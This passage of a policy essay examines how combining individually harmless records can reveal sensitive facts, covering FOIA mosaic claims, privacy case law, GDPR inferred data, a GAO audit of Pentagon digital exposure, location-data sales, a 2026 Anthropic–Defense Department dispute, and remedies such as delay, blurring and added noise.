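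*Defense and Deference* (Perlin, 2020) examined the written statements that agencies submit to justify withholding classified records. Courts upheld the government's claims 76.2% of the time even when those statements were substandard, and the quality of the statements made no statistically significant difference to the outcome. The study covers all claims under the first exemption, not only mosaic claims. The figure also does not show how many of the secrets were genuine, since an agency can defend a real secret badly.

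In 1981 the Washington Post asked for records of the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. The dispute covered 2,000 documents, so the court took the rare step of appointing someone to review a sample. The Defense Department then reexamined what it had withheld and released numerous documents, including the text of an Associated Press news report.

Perlin proposes that agencies state the probability that releasing a record would cause damage. Language models could make such estimates easier to test. Suppose an agency withholds a log because its case numbers would reveal the city where an investigation is under way. Officials could give a model the public information about the investigation and ask it 20 times to name the city, then add the log and ask 20 more times.

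| Correct without the log | Correct with the log | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 20 | 17 of 20 | The log gives the city away |
| 3 of 20 | 4 of 20 | The log adds little |
| 16 of 20 | 17 of 20 | The city is already easy to work out |

The first round accounts for the kind of lucky guessing that Al Ameen measured. A judge could read the results in private. A failed attempt would not prove the log safe, because a foreign intelligence service may hold information that is not public. But the agency would have to produce some evidence, and Pozen's main complaint was that an agency could win without any.

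Machine learning lends credibility to good-faith mosaic claims, meaning claims that individually harmless records could reveal sensitive facts when combined. In the 1980s, an agency had to imagine a hostile analyst with years to spend on old records, but now many people could do that search.

### The 1989 ruling on practical obscurity

Courts have also cited the effect of combining records as a reason to protect private people. In the Reporters Committee case, about the FBI's criminal-history summaries, or rap sheets, the Supreme Court held that when the subject is a private citizen, the interest in a summary's practical obscurity is at its strongest and the public interest in releasing it is at its weakest. Agencies may therefore withhold private citizens' rap sheets as a category, without weighing the interests in each case.

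Justice Department guidance on the ruling quotes the court's description of the rap sheets as compilations of "otherwise hard-to-obtain information" and its view that people have a strong privacy interest in compiled computer records. Assembling public facts could therefore harm someone even though none of them was secret.

The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which lost the case, has complained about its broad effects. To overcome a privacy objection, requesters have to show that a record would reveal something about how the government behaves, which is hard to do before they have seen it. The Associated Press lost a lawsuit over the clemency request of John Walker Lindh, an American who had joined the Taliban, because the government said it was protecting his privacy.

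The ruling limits what federal agencies must release, but it doesn't restrict what others may compile. A data broker can collect arrest and conviction records from every county, and an LLM agent could do the same for one person. As compiling gets easier, the court's reasoning can support either weaker or stronger protection. If the protection depends on the information being hard to obtain, it weakens as searching gets easier, and agencies have less reason to withhold their own summaries. If the harm comes from the finished file, easy compiling makes the privacy interest more important, but then the law would also have to cover private compilers.

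### European law on inferred facts

The General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, covers private compilers of data. It gives extra protection to data that reveals certain traits, including health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. In August 2022 the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required officials to declare their private interests, some of which would appear online. The declarations included the name of a spouse or partner. The court held that publishing the name could indirectly reveal a person's sexual orientation, so the extra protection applied.

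The court judged data by what a reader could deduce from it. In October 2024 it applied similar reasoning to an online pharmacy, holding that orders for medicines sold only in pharmacies are health data, even if the medicines need no prescription and the buyer is only probably the patient.

It is hard to decide which inferences should make data count as sensitive. Location records can reveal visits to a clinic or a mosque, and Staab and colleagues showed that GPT-4 could infer age, income and other traits from ordinary comments. If data counts as sensitive whenever a sensitive fact could be inferred from it, better software makes more data sensitive even though the data hasn't changed. A company that collects postal codes today might need a stronger legal reason to do so in five years.

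A leaked draft of the European Commission's proposals for changing digital law would have limited the extra protection for sensitive traits to data that reveals them directly. The Commission left that change out of the version it published in November 2025. The narrower rule would have been much easier for companies to follow, but it would have removed protection against the kind of inference that machine learning makes easier.

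### An audit of the Pentagon's digital footprint

The US Defense Department has to judge whether information it partly controls is safe to release, including press releases, its staff's social media posts and the signals from its ships. GAO examined how well it does this in the audit that included the aircraft carrier scenario.

Investigators at the U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO) started from a press release that named and pictured a service member who had completed sniper training. Using an identifier in the release, they found the person's date of birth and photographs of family members. The release was an ordinary announcement, and a reviewer who looked only at its text might well have approved it. Pentagon officials told GAO that they had seen people target service members' families during deployments.

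Part of the problem is that the department divides this work between offices. Public affairs staff review information before release, so they are often the first who could notice a risky combination of facts. Operational security managers, overseen by a different office, decide how to reduce the risk. The department's instruction on official social media does not mention that office. Another policy limits the use of personal email for sensitive official business but does not cover personal messages about unclassified matters, such as hotel bookings for official travel.

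GAO also looked at ten military services and agencies. Nine did not train people consistently on the risks of public digital information. Eight did not assess threats in all the required areas, and most assessed only operational security. Such assessments miss much of what an adversary might combine. For example, a ship's schedule falls under operational security, but a sailor's home address falls under personnel protection, so a team that checks only one of these areas will not see what the two facts reveal together.

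The ten organisations were not a representative sample, and GAO did not try to measure how much harm the gaps had caused. It made 12 recommendations on policy, cooperation, training and assessment. The department agreed with 11 and partly agreed with the other.

The department could also use software to repeat what GAO's investigators did. Chen and colleagues reported that their agent cost under $3 per person profiled. At that price, profiling all of the roughly 1.3 million active-duty troops would cost less than $4 million. But this would create a single file of the profiles an adversary wants, which the department would have to protect. It would be safer to send each person their own results and delete the department's copy.

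### Limits on selling location data

The department has little control over what data brokers sell. In January 2025 the Justice Department issued a rule that restricts sales of Americans' sensitive data to six countries of concern, including China, Russia and Iran, and to people and companies connected with them. The rule generally covers precise location data from more than 1,000 devices in a year, and any amount of such data from more than 700 listed government sites.

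The list reflects what the fitness map showed, that places can need protection as well as people. The government had to publish the list because sellers can't obey a secret one. Listing a site whose existence is secret would expose it, so only the general threshold applies to such sites.

Pentagon officials told GAO that the order behind the rule does not restrict sales within the United States or sales to foreign buyers unconnected with the listed countries. Under the rule, American brokers must make other foreign buyers promise not to pass the data on to those countries. A buyer acting secretly for one of them could make that promise anyway. The rule also does not cover data already freely available to the public, such as information in the news media, so it would not stop anyone from studying a published map.

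### The government as a buyer

US agencies buy commercial data too. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company. Agencies have argued that the ruling does not apply to data that anyone can buy. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in January 2021 that its staff had searched location data bought on Americans five times in two and a half years, without warrants. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required a court order for many such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it.

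People who object to the government buying data use its own mosaic argument. To withhold records, the government tells courts that small facts become sensitive when someone combines them. When it buys data, it relies on the fact that each record was for sale. The two positions rest on different laws, but they are hard to reconcile as descriptions of what data reveals. Justices Alito and Sotomayor supported some version of the mosaic argument in a 2012 case about a GPS tracker that police had attached to a car for four weeks, as Just Security recounts. Anyone in the street can see one car journey, but a month of journeys reveals much more about the driver's life.

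This issue was part of a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department in early 2026. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted its contract to exclude mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 26 February that the government could already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. He argued that AI could assemble these scattered records into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a massive scale.

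Sean Parnell, the department's chief spokesman, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March.

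Amodei and Parnell could both have been right about the law, because they may have meant different things by surveillance. If buying records in bulk and analysing them is legal, then "all lawful purposes" includes it, and Parnell's assurance about illegal surveillance does not cover it. The department had a good argument that Congress, not suppliers, should decide what the military may do. Anthropic answered that the law had not caught up with what AI can do. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department and then announced added wording that ruled out deliberately tracking Americans, including with purchased personal data. The department was apparently willing to accept such a limit from a supplier, at least in that form.

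### Comparing the remedies

A publisher that decides data is too revealing can withhold it, delay it, blur it, add noise to it or limit who may buy it. Each of these makes a different part of extracting sensitive facts harder.

| Remedy | Cost it raises | What it protects best | Who loses most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | Collecting | Facts that nobody else publishes | Everyone outside the government |
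| Delay | Checking, because old leads need a new observation | Things that move | Journalists and rescuers |
| Blur | Looking | Small details | Researchers who need those details |
| Add noise | Looking and checking | Individuals | People who study small places |
| Limit buyers | Collecting, for the excluded buyers | Data with few sellers | Excluded buyers, including honest ones |

Withholding data works only if the data passes RAND's second filter. It is most reliable when nobody creates the data at all. The Pentagon aimed for this in 2018 when it limited the use of location features in operational areas.

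A short delay protects ships very well. If a ship moves at speed *v* and the last known position is *t* hours old, it could be anywhere in an area of:

*area = π × (v × t)²*

A vessel travelling at 15 knots could be anywhere within about 2,400 square kilometres an hour after it was last seen, and within 1.4 million after a day. Each further day of delay adds more area to search but less practical protection, because most searchers would already have given up. Delay does not protect a building, and it only postpones the discovery of routines, such as the length of submarine patrols. Yet the 2026 limits on satellite images held back pictures of entire countries for months.

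Blurring reduces detail quickly, because doubling the width of a pixel leaves an object with a quarter as many pixels. It works best when a publisher blurs everything equally. In 2018 Korda reported that the Russian map service Yandex had blurred more than 300 sites in Israel and Turkey while leaving their surroundings sharp. Anyone could find the sites by looking for the blurs, then view them on another map. Software that recognises blurred patches could do this for a whole country.

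The US Census Bureau added noise, or small random changes, to its published 2020 results after attacking its own 2010 tables. By combining the published counts, its staff exactly reconstructed the age, sex, race, ethnicity and census block of 46% of the population. They could then correctly name about 17% of the population by matching these records with commercial data. The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper replied that chance could explain much of the reconstruction's success, since many blocks contain several people who are alike. The noise protects people but makes small towns harder to study, because it can be large compared with the true count.

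Adding noise, like removing names from the fitness map, protects groups much less than individuals. If Strava had added random noise with a standard deviation of 10 to the number of passes in each pixel, a path that one person had used three times would disappear into the noise. But a 1.2-kilometre running loop around a base covers about 500 pixels, and averaging over them reduces the noise to 10/√500, or about 0.45. Even if soldiers had run the loop only three times, the average would be nearly seven times larger than the remaining noise. The searcher has to guess the shape of the loop, but a program could try a million shapes and almost never find such a strong signal by chance. Adding enough noise to hide the base would also ruin the map for everyone else.

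Restricting who can buy a dataset leaves it intact for approved buyers, so if the seller sets the limits carefully, the public loses less than it would if the data were withheld. Restrictions work poorly when buyers can resell the data or when a foreign supplier offers the same thing. They also tend to exclude the wrong people, because an intelligence service can buy through a company in a third country, while a foreign newspaper or university will usually apply under its own name and can be refused.
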